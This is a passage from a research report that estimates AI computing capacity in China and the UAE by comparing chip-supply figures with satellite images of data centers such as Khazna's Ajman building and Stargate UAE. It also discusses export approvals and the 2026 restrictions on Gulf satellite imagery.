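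A few large sites are known but missing from the table. China Mobile's two new buildings in Horinger have 120 MW of IT power, enough for about 58,000 H100e if they are full of Ascend 910Cs. A much larger site may exist at an undisclosed location. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center and switched on part of it. If the 1 GW is IT power, the site could hold 275,000 H100e with Ascend 950DTs or 485,000 with 910Cs. The lower figure would nearly double the located total once the building was full. But developers in China can build data centers faster than Huawei can supply chips, so the part in use may be small.

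Finally, some of the missing chips may never have reached China. If Megaspeed's 50,000 are still in Southeast Asia, or if IFP has overestimated smuggling, the supply total is too high and outsiders have mapped a larger share of China's chips than it seems.

### Coverage of the rest of the world

Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, a much larger share than it covers of China's. At its launch, the database had 13 American sites with about 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI calculates the 46% figure the same way as the Chinese share above, by comparing the computing power at the sites in the database with its estimate of all chips sold. Both numbers are uncertain, so the 90% interval is wide, from 30% to 79%.

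Few of the sites are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports three out of 86 in September 2026, and attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. By late November the five campuses above made up 5.6% of the 15.7 GW of IT power in the database. China's share of the world's chips is probably higher, since ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million H100e would be about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

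Epoch AI's method for finding sites favors the United States. It starts from news reports, company announcements and databases, then looks for an exact address, often in a permit. American AI companies also concentrate their chips on a few very large campuses, so finding ten of them covers a large part of the market. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the database more balanced, but each one takes similar effort and adds much less computing power. Finding another site the size of Zhangbei would raise the share of China's chips that have been located by only about one percentage point.

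### Assumptions that both methods share

The comparison would be circular if the site estimates came from the supply estimates. The two are partly connected, because Epoch AI often uses sales or ownership data to infer a site's chips, though not its power.

Estimates of chip ownership can themselves draw on data center analysis, which makes checking one against the other circular. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists its own data center analysis among the sources for who owns which chips. Epoch AI says it estimated xAI's holdings from its study of xAI's sites, and Amazon's partly in the same way. To avoid circularity, it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates a site. The risk is smaller for Huawei's campuses because researchers can estimate Huawei's output from dies and memory without knowing where the chips went.

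The supply estimates are less independent of each other. ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei, the H20 and the MI308X, AMD's counterpart to the H20, from Epoch AI. An error in those figures would therefore affect ChinaTalk's total, Epoch AI's total and the chip mix at Horinger. The rating of 0.76 H100e for the 910C is another shared assumption. If the chip is slower than Huawei claims, the estimates of located computing and national supply are both too high, but correcting them would barely change the ratio between them.

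### Which errors the comparison can catch

The comparison is most useful for catching overestimates, because the mapped sites cannot contain more chips of a given type than Chinese companies obtained. The estimates for the Ascend 910C and the H20 both pass this test. Epoch AI's figures imply about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs at Horinger and 161,000 at VNET, or 29% of the 907,000 sold by March 2026. For the H20, Globaia's copy of the data has 213,000 at Zhangbei, and Epoch AI now assumes another 84,000 at Wuhu, which together make up 20% of the 1.5 million sold.

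The date makes the VNET estimate harder to reconcile with the supply of chips. VNET's buildings supposedly held 161,000 910Cs by December 2025, when Huawei had sold about 650,000. A quarter of all 910Cs is a lot for one rented campus, particularly as Huawei was also filling its own data centers and selling to the state carriers. This is another reason to think that VNET's halls filled gradually, as its financial reports suggest, or that they contain a mixture of chips.

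The test is too loose to establish which chips a building contains. If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with 910Cs instead of H20s, it would have needed 108,000 to 123,000 of them. The three campuses would then account for about 42% of Huawei's sales up to March 2026, which is still possible. The mistake would not show up in the supply figures, even though the campus would have nearly three times its estimated computing power.

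Underestimates are even harder to detect. About nine tenths of the chips are unlocated, so Epoch AI could have missed half the capacity of every campus on its list and the total would still fit easily within the supply. An analyst also can't tell from a national count whether the chips in a building are switched on or who is using them. Listing the Ulanqab campus in another province, or assigning it to Tencent instead of ByteDance, wouldn't change the national total.

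## Khazna's data center in Ajman: announced dates against satellite images

Gulf developers announce data centers early and in some detail, so outsiders usually start with the announcement and then check whether construction is on schedule. One of the best-documented examples is a data center in Ajman, the smallest emirate in the UAE. Khazna Data Centers, a developer majority-owned by the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, announced it in October 2024. In the study cited earlier, the Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements with eight satellite images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

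### One building, 20 halls and two dates

Khazna announced its Ajman data center at Gitex Global, a technology fair in Dubai. Khazna Data Centers' *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024) describes a facility of 100,000 square meters with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said it had already broken ground, was on track to finish in 15 months, and would have the data center operational by the third quarter of 2025. Cabral (2024) reported the same quarter in *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* after interviewing the company's chief executive.

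If the 15 months began with the announcement, they would end in January 2026, and the two dates would conflict. The dates are compatible if Khazna was counting from the middle of 2024, or if it planned to open some halls before finishing the rest. The Federation treats them as a single promise to open between July and September 2025.

Khazna's press release does not specify whether the 100 MW is IT power or total power. Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*, from February 2026, lists 5 MW of IT capacity per hall, which settles that the 100 MW is IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the building would need about 140 MW in total. The certificate covers only the design, so it is not evidence of construction. Uptime also certifies finished buildings, including 22 of Khazna's 30 UAE data centers. That certification for Ajman would be good evidence that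 the building was complete.

The reported costs differ too much to help check the data center's size. Khazna called the project a "multi-billion-dirham investment", but MEED's *Khazna announces first AI-enhanced data centre in UAE* (2024) put the expected cost at about one billion dirhams ($272 million). That is $2.7 million per megawatt, slightly less than the cost per megawatt in China Mobile's Horinger contract. At Epoch AI's standard $12 million per megawatt for construction and land, the building would cost about 4.4 billion dirhams. MEED's figure may cover only part of the work.

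The Ajman data center would add about a fifth to the UAE's operating data center capacity, which Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026) puts at 476 MW.

### What the eight images show

All eight images were free. Two came from Sentinel-2, at a resolution of 10 m. The other six were sharper Airbus images on Google Earth, which does not display their exact resolution.

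| Date | Source | Visible state of the site |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Google Earth | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | Sentinel-2 | Outline of the perimeter, with a dark line inside it |
| November 16, 2024 | Google Earth | The dark line is the beginning of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | Google Earth | Foundations incomplete, with bare ground to the east |
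| May 28, 2025 | Google Earth | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark base layer |
| June 10, 2025 | Google Earth | More of the same foundation work |
| August 22, 2025 | Google Earth | Thin metal supports nearly complete, but bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | Sentinel-2 | Roof well advanced |

The images support Khazna's claim that it had broken ground by mid-October 2024. They also show the limits of 10 m resolution. In the October image, the Federation could recognize the dark line only as disturbed ground, and it needed a sharper image from a month later to identify the line as a road. If the 100,000 square meters are all at ground level, the facility covers only about 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, which is enough to follow the outline and the roof but not to count cooling units.

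The study divides data center construction into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, outer walls, cooling and substations, and commissioning (the testing before a building opens). Ajman was at the foundations stage in April 2025 and at steel framing in late August, about five weeks before the end of the promised quarter. The building could not have been operational by the end of September in any sense Khazna might have meant.

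### The dispute over steel

On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the building's "steel structures" were complete. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* and Arabian Business repeated the claim, but they relied on the company's statement and so add no independent evidence.

The Federation concludes that the claim was wrong because an April 3 image shows unfinished foundations. But builders could have made progress in the 18 days between that image and Khazna's statement. The later images are stronger evidence, because they show foundation work still under way in May and June and the metal supports only nearing completion in August, four months after the statement.

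The Federation acknowledges that by "steel structures" Khazna may have meant steel that a supplier had made but builders had not yet put up, or only the steel for the first phase of the project. Much of the unfinished work in the images is at the eastern end, so a claim about only the western part would be harder to disprove. But Khazna's statement, as MEED reports it, has no such qualification, and a reader would reasonably take it to mean that the frame was standing.

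In the same statement, Khazna said it now expected to complete the "initial project phase" in December 2026, at least 15 months after the original completion date. Khazna's claim about steel exaggerated its progress, but the new date gave a fairly accurate idea of the schedule.

The images gave outsiders little advance warning of the delay. Even an analyst who saw the April 3 image immediately would have had less than three weeks to question the original date before Khazna dropped it. Free high-resolution images often appear late, and the Federation's study mentions a satellite launch in March 2026, so it came out almost a year after the statement. The study is mainly useful for checking Khazna's reliability. The company was right about breaking ground, far too optimistic about the opening, and probably wrong about the steel.

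### From the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026

Khazna's second announced date has stood unchanged for much longer than its first did. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last updated on November 18, 2026, the Ajman building was delayed by over a year and is due in December 2026. Epoch AI also uses the building's progress to help date two similar buildings in Abu Dhabi.

The capacity Khazna promised for December 2026 may be much less than 100 MW. Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* lists the first phase as 30 MW, or six of the 20 halls. This profile comes from a market research firm and is weaker evidence than a company filing, but it fits Khazna's own wording about an initial phase. The original announcement mentioned no phases, so if Jain is right, Khazna has reduced the capacity it first promised as well as delayed it.

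The latest news comes from the Gitex fair in December 2026. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) reports that Khazna had completed major construction stages at two AI data center projects. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, writes that the company was "set to deliver" the 100 MW site in Ajman, which implies that the handover was near but had not happened by December 8.

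| Date of statement | Source | Promised date | State in the nearest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Khazna Data Centers | Third quarter of 2025 | Perimeter and start of a road (October 14, 2024) |
| April 21, 2025 | Khazna, as reported by MEED | December 2026, for the first phase | Incomplete foundations (April 3, 2025) |
| October 27, 2025 | S&P Global | "By 2026" | Roof well advanced (November 13, 2025) |
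| April 30, 2026 | Jain | December 2026, for a first phase of 30 MW | None |
| November 18, 2026 | Epoch AI | December 2026 | None |
| December 8, 2026 | Nagraj | "Set to deliver" | None |

The last three rows have no image because the Federation's series ends in November 2025. Epoch AI's comparison with Abu Dhabi also uses the state of the buildings that month, so its date for Ajman probably comes from Khazna rather than from newer images. The two organizations' findings are not fully independent, because the analyst who wrote the Federation's study had worked on Epoch AI's database.

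If the data center opens in December 2026, the project will have taken 26 months from its announcement, which is within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation gives as the usual time from concept to commissioning. A 15-month schedule is possible, since Chinese developers often build 100 MW in under a year. An analyst could therefore have used the industry norm to question Khazna's first date, but needed the images to rule it out.

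The building may not be full of working chips when Khazna delivers it, because Khazna is a wholesale provider and its customers would normally install their own servers. If the halls are ready in December, computing would start in about March 2027, based on Epoch AI's usual allowance of three months for installing servers. VNET's experience in China suggests that filling all the halls could take a year.

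### Reading images in the Gulf

Power equipment is harder to interpret in Ajman than in Memphis. The Federation identifies a white-roofed rectangular building northwest of the site as a power station belonging to the local utility, Etihad Water and Electricity (EtihadWE). Like the indoor substations described earlier, it could pass for a warehouse from above. Utilities may choose this design because of the heat, to reduce noise, or to use gas-insulated equipment.

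The power station was already there in May 2024, before work on the data center began. It could also serve the housing development to the east, and the Federation warns that power equipment beside a data center may be unrelated to it. The Federation used utility labels to help estimate a substation's capacity in Memphis, but it had no such labels for Ajman.

The grid will supply most of the electricity. Khazna's press release names the utility EtihadWE as the primary supplier, and EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024) carries the same announcement. Analysts therefore can't expect to find gas turbines to count, as they could at xAI's site. Backup generators should still be visible, but their capacity may not match the building's full load.

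Early groundwork is also a poor guide to the opening date. The fenced yards were visible in May 2024, 11 months before the image that shows incomplete foundations. Allowing two years from first groundwork to operation, about what Epoch AI expects for the newer buildings at Ulanqab, would have given an opening date of May 2026. Clearing can be hard to see in the desert because there are few trees or fields to remove, and sand, fresh concrete and a pale roof may look alike in a coarse image.

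Some of the clues that helped in northern China won't be available in Ajman. Snow won't settle on idle chillers, and the air is rarely cold enough for cooling towers to produce visible plumes. The data center will also use liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips through pipes. The heat still has to leave the building, but some of the equipment that moves it can be indoors.

The Gulf's weather makes satellite monitoring easier. The skies over Ajman are usually clear apart from dust and haze, whereas clouds often block images of rainy regions. Sentinel-2 normally passes every few days, so its free images could fill the gap of more than four months between the study's November and April images. The Sentinel-2 images would be sharp enough to show roughly when foundation work began.

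The building also has few neighbors, so an analyst is less likely to confuse it with another company's data center than in Ulanqab, where several large campuses are close together. Maps of the UAE do not have the deliberate shift that China requires, so the coordinates the Federation published should match the site without correction.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use.

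The Federation accepts that satellite images cannot show chips or other indoor equipment, but says they can still provide an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images taken during construction may show the layout of the foundations, which an analyst might use to estimate how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold.

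The Ajman case supports the part of the reply about construction. Satellite images confirmed one of Khazna's claims, cast serious doubt on another and showed that the original opening date was impossible, all without help from the company or a permit office. Heim and Pilz's objection does not conflict with this, because it is about what is inside the building.

The 100 MW capacity figure still comes entirely from Khazna and a certificate for its designs, and this case does not test it. The last high-resolution image dates from August 2025, before the roof was finished, so there was no complete set of cooling units to count. The Federation also does not estimate the number of racks from the foundations.

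For capacity, the Federation relies on its other case study, xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. It reports that Epoch AI estimated that site's capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW from its cooling, while the published figure was 300 MW. A range that wide can distinguish a small data center from a very large one, but it could not show whether Ajman had reached 100 MW or was still well short of it. Cooling equipment also indicates the most power a site can use, whereas Heim and Pilz were concerned with the power it actually uses.

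The Ajman building's computing capacity depends heavily on which chips it holds. If customers filled all 20 halls (100 MW) with Nvidia H100s, at the 1.39 kW per chip implied for Colossus 1, the building would hold about 72,000 of them. With the newer chips that Epoch AI assumes for the Abu Dhabi buildings, the same power would support the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s, and the building could look identical. If only the 30 MW first phase opened, with H100s, the total would be about 22,000. A sharp image might show that only part of the building had opened, but only if Khazna installed the cooling equipment in phases.

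The surest way to identify the chips is to inspect the data center in person. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses on-site inspections, which would allow direct checks of a data center's size and hardware. Inspectors would need permission to enter, while satellite images are available for anyone to buy.

Thermal images could show whether the halls are running. SatVu, the company behind HotSat-2, says its images can record activity by day and night and that a future group of satellites could pass up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. If the 20 halls share 100,000 square meters equally on one floor, each covers about 70 by 70 m, or 20 by 20 pixels at HotSat-2's best resolution. Images taken at night, when the sun is not heating the roof, might show how many halls are giving off heat, and so whether Khazna has opened six of them or all 20.

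## Stargate UAE and the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi

G42 and its American partners use three capacity figures for their project in Abu Dhabi, and news reports often confuse them. The whole campus is supposed to reach 5 GW. That includes a 1 GW cluster intended for OpenAI, called Stargate UAE, whose first two buildings account for 200 MW. As of December 2026, those two were the only buildings on the campus that Khazna, G42's data center developer, said it had finished.

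### A 5 GW plan, a 1 GW cluster and two buildings

The US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW data center as the start of a 5 GW campus, with G42 leading a consortium that includes American companies. A week later, OpenAI, G42 and their partners announced the 1 GW cluster as Stargate UAE and said its first 200 MW would start running in 2026.

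| Capacity | Who announced it | What it probably measures | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW campus | US and UAE governments, May 15, 2025 | Unclear | Planned, and the layout may change |
| 1 GW Stargate UAE | Both governments, then OpenAI, G42 and partners on May 22, 2025 | IT power | 200 MW built, no sign of the rest |
| 200 MW first phase | OpenAI, G42 and partners, May 22, 2025 | IT power | Built and about to be tested, not shown to be operating |

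The Commerce Department used "phase 1" to mean the 1 GW data center, but when Nagraj reported on December 8, 2026, that the first phase was complete, the term referred to the two buildings. A reader who combined the two reports would think that 1 GW was ready, five times the actual capacity.

The 200 MW is most likely IT power. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* calls it "computing capacity", Epoch AI treats it as IT power, and the 100 MW that Khazna advertises for its similar building in Ajman also turned out to be IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the two buildings would need about 280 MW in total. If the 200 MW included cooling, about 143 MW would be left for the computers.

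It is harder to tell whether the 5 GW includes cooling. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, calls it the campus's target computing capacity, which suggests IT power alone. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently demands. That implies a national demand of 20 GW if the 5 GW includes cooling, or 28 GW if it does not. Demand in a Gulf summer is far above the yearly average, so either reading could be right.

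According to Telecompaper, construction of the two buildings has finished and they are entering commissioning. The only published evidence is Khazna's statement and a photograph supplied by G42. If installing servers takes the three months that Epoch AI usually allows, the buildings would be running in about March 2027. The partners therefore look unlikely to meet their target of running 200 MW in 2026, unless a few halls open before the others.

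Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives the third quarter of 2026 for the first 200 MW, while TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that it would open before the end of the year. A slip to the fourth quarter would be a modest delay compared with the one in Ajman.

### One image and a projection to 2028

Epoch AI's page on Stargate UAE was last updated on November 18, 2026, but its latest image, which is also its only high-resolution one, is from November 16, 2025. Everything on the page about 2026 is a projection.

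Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 to June 9, 2025. In the November image, both buildings were partly built, and Epoch AI saw no clear evidence that work on any others had begun. It lists the cooling type as unknown, so the 200 MW figure cannot come from the cooling model it used for Horinger. The figure comes from the developers, and the only support for it in the image is that two large buildings were under construction.

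To estimate the opening date, Epoch AI compared the two buildings with the delayed one in Ajman, due in December 2026. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one. At the same pace, they would have been ready between March and June 2027, but Epoch AI judged that they were progressing faster and estimated that they would open on December 1, 2026.

It was right about the pace. Khazna finished the buildings about 18 months after land clearing began, whereas in Ajman the construction yards were already in place 31 months before the promised delivery. But the opening date was too early, because Khazna was only starting to test the buildings a week after that date.

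The projection for the full 1 GW is weaker. In its optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that construction of eight more 100 MW buildings starts at once in December 2025 and takes a year and a half per building, so that capacity reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's median date is January 2028 because it expects the starts to be staggered over several months, as they were at OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

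Khazna's December statement makes January 2028 hard to meet. Telecompaper reports that mobilization for the next phase, which normally means bringing in crews and equipment, was only getting underway. If construction of all eight buildings started in January 2027 and took 18 months, the cluster would reach 1 GW in July 2028. Staggered starts would push that to around the end of 2028. An earlier date is possible only if Khazna had already begun building some of them after November 2025.

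Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to provide 253,000 H100e. That is three quarters of the combined computing power of the five Chinese campuses with published estimates, but it would need less than a quarter of their IT power because the UAE can buy much better chips. Epoch AI projects 2,021,000 H100e at 1 GW, which is more than Colossus 2 has today.

The reported cost of the 1 GW project is $30 billion. Construction and land would cost about $12 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate of $12 million per megawatt, so the $30 billion probably also covers a large share of the chips. Epoch AI's own total of $37.9 billion comes from its standard rates, so the difference between the two totals is little evidence about Abu Dhabi.

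### Plans to split up the campus

The 5 GW campus may never be built as a single site. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war with Iran (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The original design was for a campus of 26 square kilometers, but four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

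The war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which responded by attacking Gulf states that host US forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

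All six of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to settling on a new plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under "continuous review", which leaves room for a redesign. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave the official figures of a 1 GW cluster within a 5 GW campus, though that capacity might no longer all be planned for one site.

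Reuters' sources expected the first phase to stay where it is, with some added protection. Its article uses "first phase" for the whole 1 GW cluster, so the eight remaining buildings should also go up in Abu Dhabi. If the sources meant only the first 200 MW, Khazna could build the other 800 MW elsewhere, and an analyst watching the original site would wrongly conclude that the expansion had stalled.

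A network of sites would be harder to measure than a single campus. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, the 5 GW would appear in its database as several smaller sites, and someone would have to find each one. Officials are also considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. Those would still need surface equipment to release heat, but that equipment might be some distance from the computers.

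Protective measures could also cause the cooling model to overestimate IT power if an analyst counts backup equipment. One source expected the developers to add backup cooling systems, which look the same from above as the cooling a building normally uses.

### What the export approvals show

Chips are easier to identify in Abu Dhabi than in China. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, so Stargate UAE is unlikely to run on Huawei chips. The US government also controls exports of Nvidia's best chips, so its approvals have capped how many G42 could legally have.

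In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement with the US to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, the same number it allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain. In July 2026, it removed the license requirement for G42.

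The 2025 figure of 500,000 chips comes from a reported understanding between governments, which did not authorize any shipments. The 35,000 figure, also from 2025, comes from an authorization, but that does not show that Nvidia delivered the chips or that G42 installed them in Abu Dhabi.

At 2.5 H100e for each Nvidia B200 or B300, the first 200 MW would need:

253,000 H100e ÷ 2.5 ≈ 101,000 chips

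That is almost exactly one year of the reported allowance, which Epoch AI describes as available to "G42 and/or Oracle". The November authorization would have covered only about a third of them, enough chips to use roughly 70 MW. Even if the Commerce Department was counting GB300 "superchips", which each contain two of Nvidia's AI chips, the authorization would have covered about 70%. So before July 2026, the publicly known authorization for G42 was too small for the two buildings under construction.

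The computing capacity of the full 1 GW depends much more on the type of chip. Nvidia has announced 1.2 EFLOPS of 8-bit computing for a rack of 72 chips from its next generation, Rubin, or about 8.4 H100e per chip.

| Chips used for 2,021,000 H100e | Number needed | Years at 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| B300s only | 808,000 | 8.1 |
| B300s in the first 200 MW, then Rubin | 312,000 | 3.1 |
| Rubin only | 241,000 | 2.4 |

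A 1 GW cluster could not power the 808,000 chips in the B300 row. They would need 1.6 GW at the roughly 2 kW per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures for the first phase. Epoch AI must be assuming newer chips for the later buildings, because it projects about 1.75 times as much computing per megawatt there as in the first two.

The mixed case is the most realistic of the three. It needs slightly more than three years of the allowance, which Reuters said would start in 2025. G42 could therefore have had almost enough chips by the end of 2027, shortly before Epoch AI's date for 1 GW, but only if it could carry over unused allowance from earlier years.

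The chip limit also depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner, but if Oracle owned some of them, it might have been able to use the much larger share of the 500,000 chips a year that the agreement set aside for American companies. At the full 500,000 a year, even 808,000 B300s would have taken only about 20 months. The 100,000 figure was therefore a firm limit on G42 but not necessarily on Stargate UAE.

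The new rule has since made this calculation mostly out of date. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported on July 10 that the United States was loosening its export controls on the UAE and that G42, its cloud company Core42, and American companies operating in the country no longer need licenses for AI chips and servers. Epoch AI's page still cited the allowance of 100,000 chips in November, but that number no longer limits what G42 can buy.

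G42 may be able to buy chips without a license only temporarily. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that the company has nine months to become American, which would give it until about April 2027. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) says G42 has a plan to do so. If it misses the deadline, Washington could bring back the license requirement before Khazna finishes the next buildings.

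*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule and called on the commerce secretary to testify. Her objections centered on national security and on MGX, a state-backed investment firm whose license applications the department promised to "favorably review".

The rule also leaves outside researchers with less information. A license can come with a published number, as G42's did in November 2025, but a company that needs no license has nothing to announce. Customs records of servers entering the UAE might be the best substitute. They would include servers for Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, so an analyst could use them to test a total for the country but not for Stargate UAE.

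Export approvals also reveal little about who uses the chips. Mattone notes that critics fear G42 could rent computing power to Chinese customers. The November 2026 US rule on overseas rentals is meant to prevent that, but neither a license nor a satellite image would show whether it was working.

### A year of withheld images

In 2026, analysts checking Khazna's progress often could not buy American satellite images of the Gulf. The restrictions began with Planet Labs, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day. The company tightened them in three steps within a month.

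| Date in 2026 | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet | New images of the Gulf states held back for 96 hours |
| March 10 | Planet | Delay extended to 14 days |
| April 4 | Planet | Images withheld indefinitely, back to March 9 |
| Early July | Planet | Restrictions eased and older images released |
| July | European Union | Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman delayed by 24 hours |
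| November | European Union | Limits on distributing its Middle East images reported |

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Planet first called the hold a temporary measure for the safety of people on the ground and did not say whether the US government had asked for it. By April, Al-Monitor reported, Planet was telling customers that the government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the conflict region. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported in March that Vantor, the other big American provider, was restricting its images too. Vantor said it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request.

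The official reason for the indefinite hold on the images was that Iran could use them to find targets. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that there was no evidence Iran had used images from American companies, and that Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem. He guessed that the hold had more to do with embarrassment over what open-source researchers had revealed about the war.

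A two-week delay makes almost no difference to someone tracking a data center that takes 18 months to build. An indefinite hold leaves a gap in the record, though it can be filled later. When Planet eased its restrictions after nearly four months, customers gained access to images taken during the blackout, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). If those images included Abu Dhabi, an analyst could then have reconstructed the spring's progress there.

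How much Planet released is uncertain. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on July 7, two days after SatNews' article. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a New York Times report that restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, including places without an official US presence. Later that month, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026) described Planet's access as partly restored. Some recent images were available, since Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport from September 18. A company would be especially cautious about images of a data center near an air base with US troops.

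The blackout does not fully explain why Epoch AI's page has no newer image. Planet's first hold came almost four months after the November 2025 image, and European companies kept selling images of the region. Epoch AI may have decided that a better date for one unfinished site did not justify buying another sharp image.

Maps and databases have become less open too. Data Center Map withholds addresses and coordinates in some countries from the public "due to the current geopolitical situation in parts of the Middle East", though paying subscribers can still see them. It gives Stargate UAE's location only as near Abu Dhabi. This makes it harder for outside researchers to find the buildings or check whether two databases list the same ones. It will do little to stop Iran, which has already published a map of the supposed site.

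More restrictions may follow. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government, Militarnyi reports. The US government is these companies' biggest customer, so an informal request to withhold images can be as effective as an order. According to CJR, the government has never formally used its legal power to make a company withhold them.

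### What radar and coarser images can replace

The best free substitute is Sentinel-2. Its 10 m images could show when Khazna starts the next eight buildings, which is the most important open question about Stargate UAE because the 1 GW projection depends on it. Each building should be about as large as the one in Ajman, so an analyst could tell when the ground is cleared and when the roofs are finished, to within a few days in clear weather.

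The EU's 24-hour delay on Copernicus images should not hinder monitoring of the campus. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* says the delay applies only to part of the Sea of Oman, and *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* describes a zone around the shipping routes to the Strait of Hormuz. Abu Dhabi is on the other side of the strait. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes the affected area as "the Gulf", which seems to include Abu Dhabi, but a day's delay would not matter even if the zone did include the campus.

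The measures reported in November could be more serious. Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Union is restricting the release of its satellite images of the Middle East to protect European interests from possible threats. A longer hold on Sentinel-2 images of Abu Dhabi would remove the main free way to check Khazna's construction claims.

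Sentinel-1 uses radar, so it can also record the site at night and through dust. It sends microwaves toward the ground and measures how strongly they return. Flat sand reflects most of them away from the satellite, while walls and metal frames send many back, so a new building appears as a bright patch where the ground used to be dark. CJR reports that the investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 data to map war damage across Iran and the Gulf. Similar before-and-after comparisons could show when a steel frame goes up in Abu Dhabi, or whether an attack has damaged a finished hall.

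Estimating capacity requires sharper images than either satellite provides. In its usual mode over land, Sentinel-1 resolves details of about 5 by 20 m, which is too coarse for counting cooling units, let alone their fans. With only these images, an analyst might establish that Khazna had ten buildings standing but would have to rely on the company's claim that each could supply 100 MW of IT power.

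The analyst would need an image from another company for that. CJR found that journalists had bought some images of the region from Airbus, which is based in France, and that Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. Airbus would not discuss its policy on releasing images. isstracker.pl's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* also reports that European firms took on customers whom American providers had cut off.

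Chinese companies also offered images of places for which American firms had stopped supplying them, according to a former US official quoted by Militarnyi. These companies are a riskier source for American researchers because in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. Buyers may also worry that the images have been altered. The Washington Post checked Iranian images of damaged US bases for alterations by laying them over older Planet images and newer, lower-resolution European ones. An analyst could test a Chinese image of Stargate UAE in the same way, but the comparison would confirm only large features such as roofs and roads, not details as small as a few extra cooling units.

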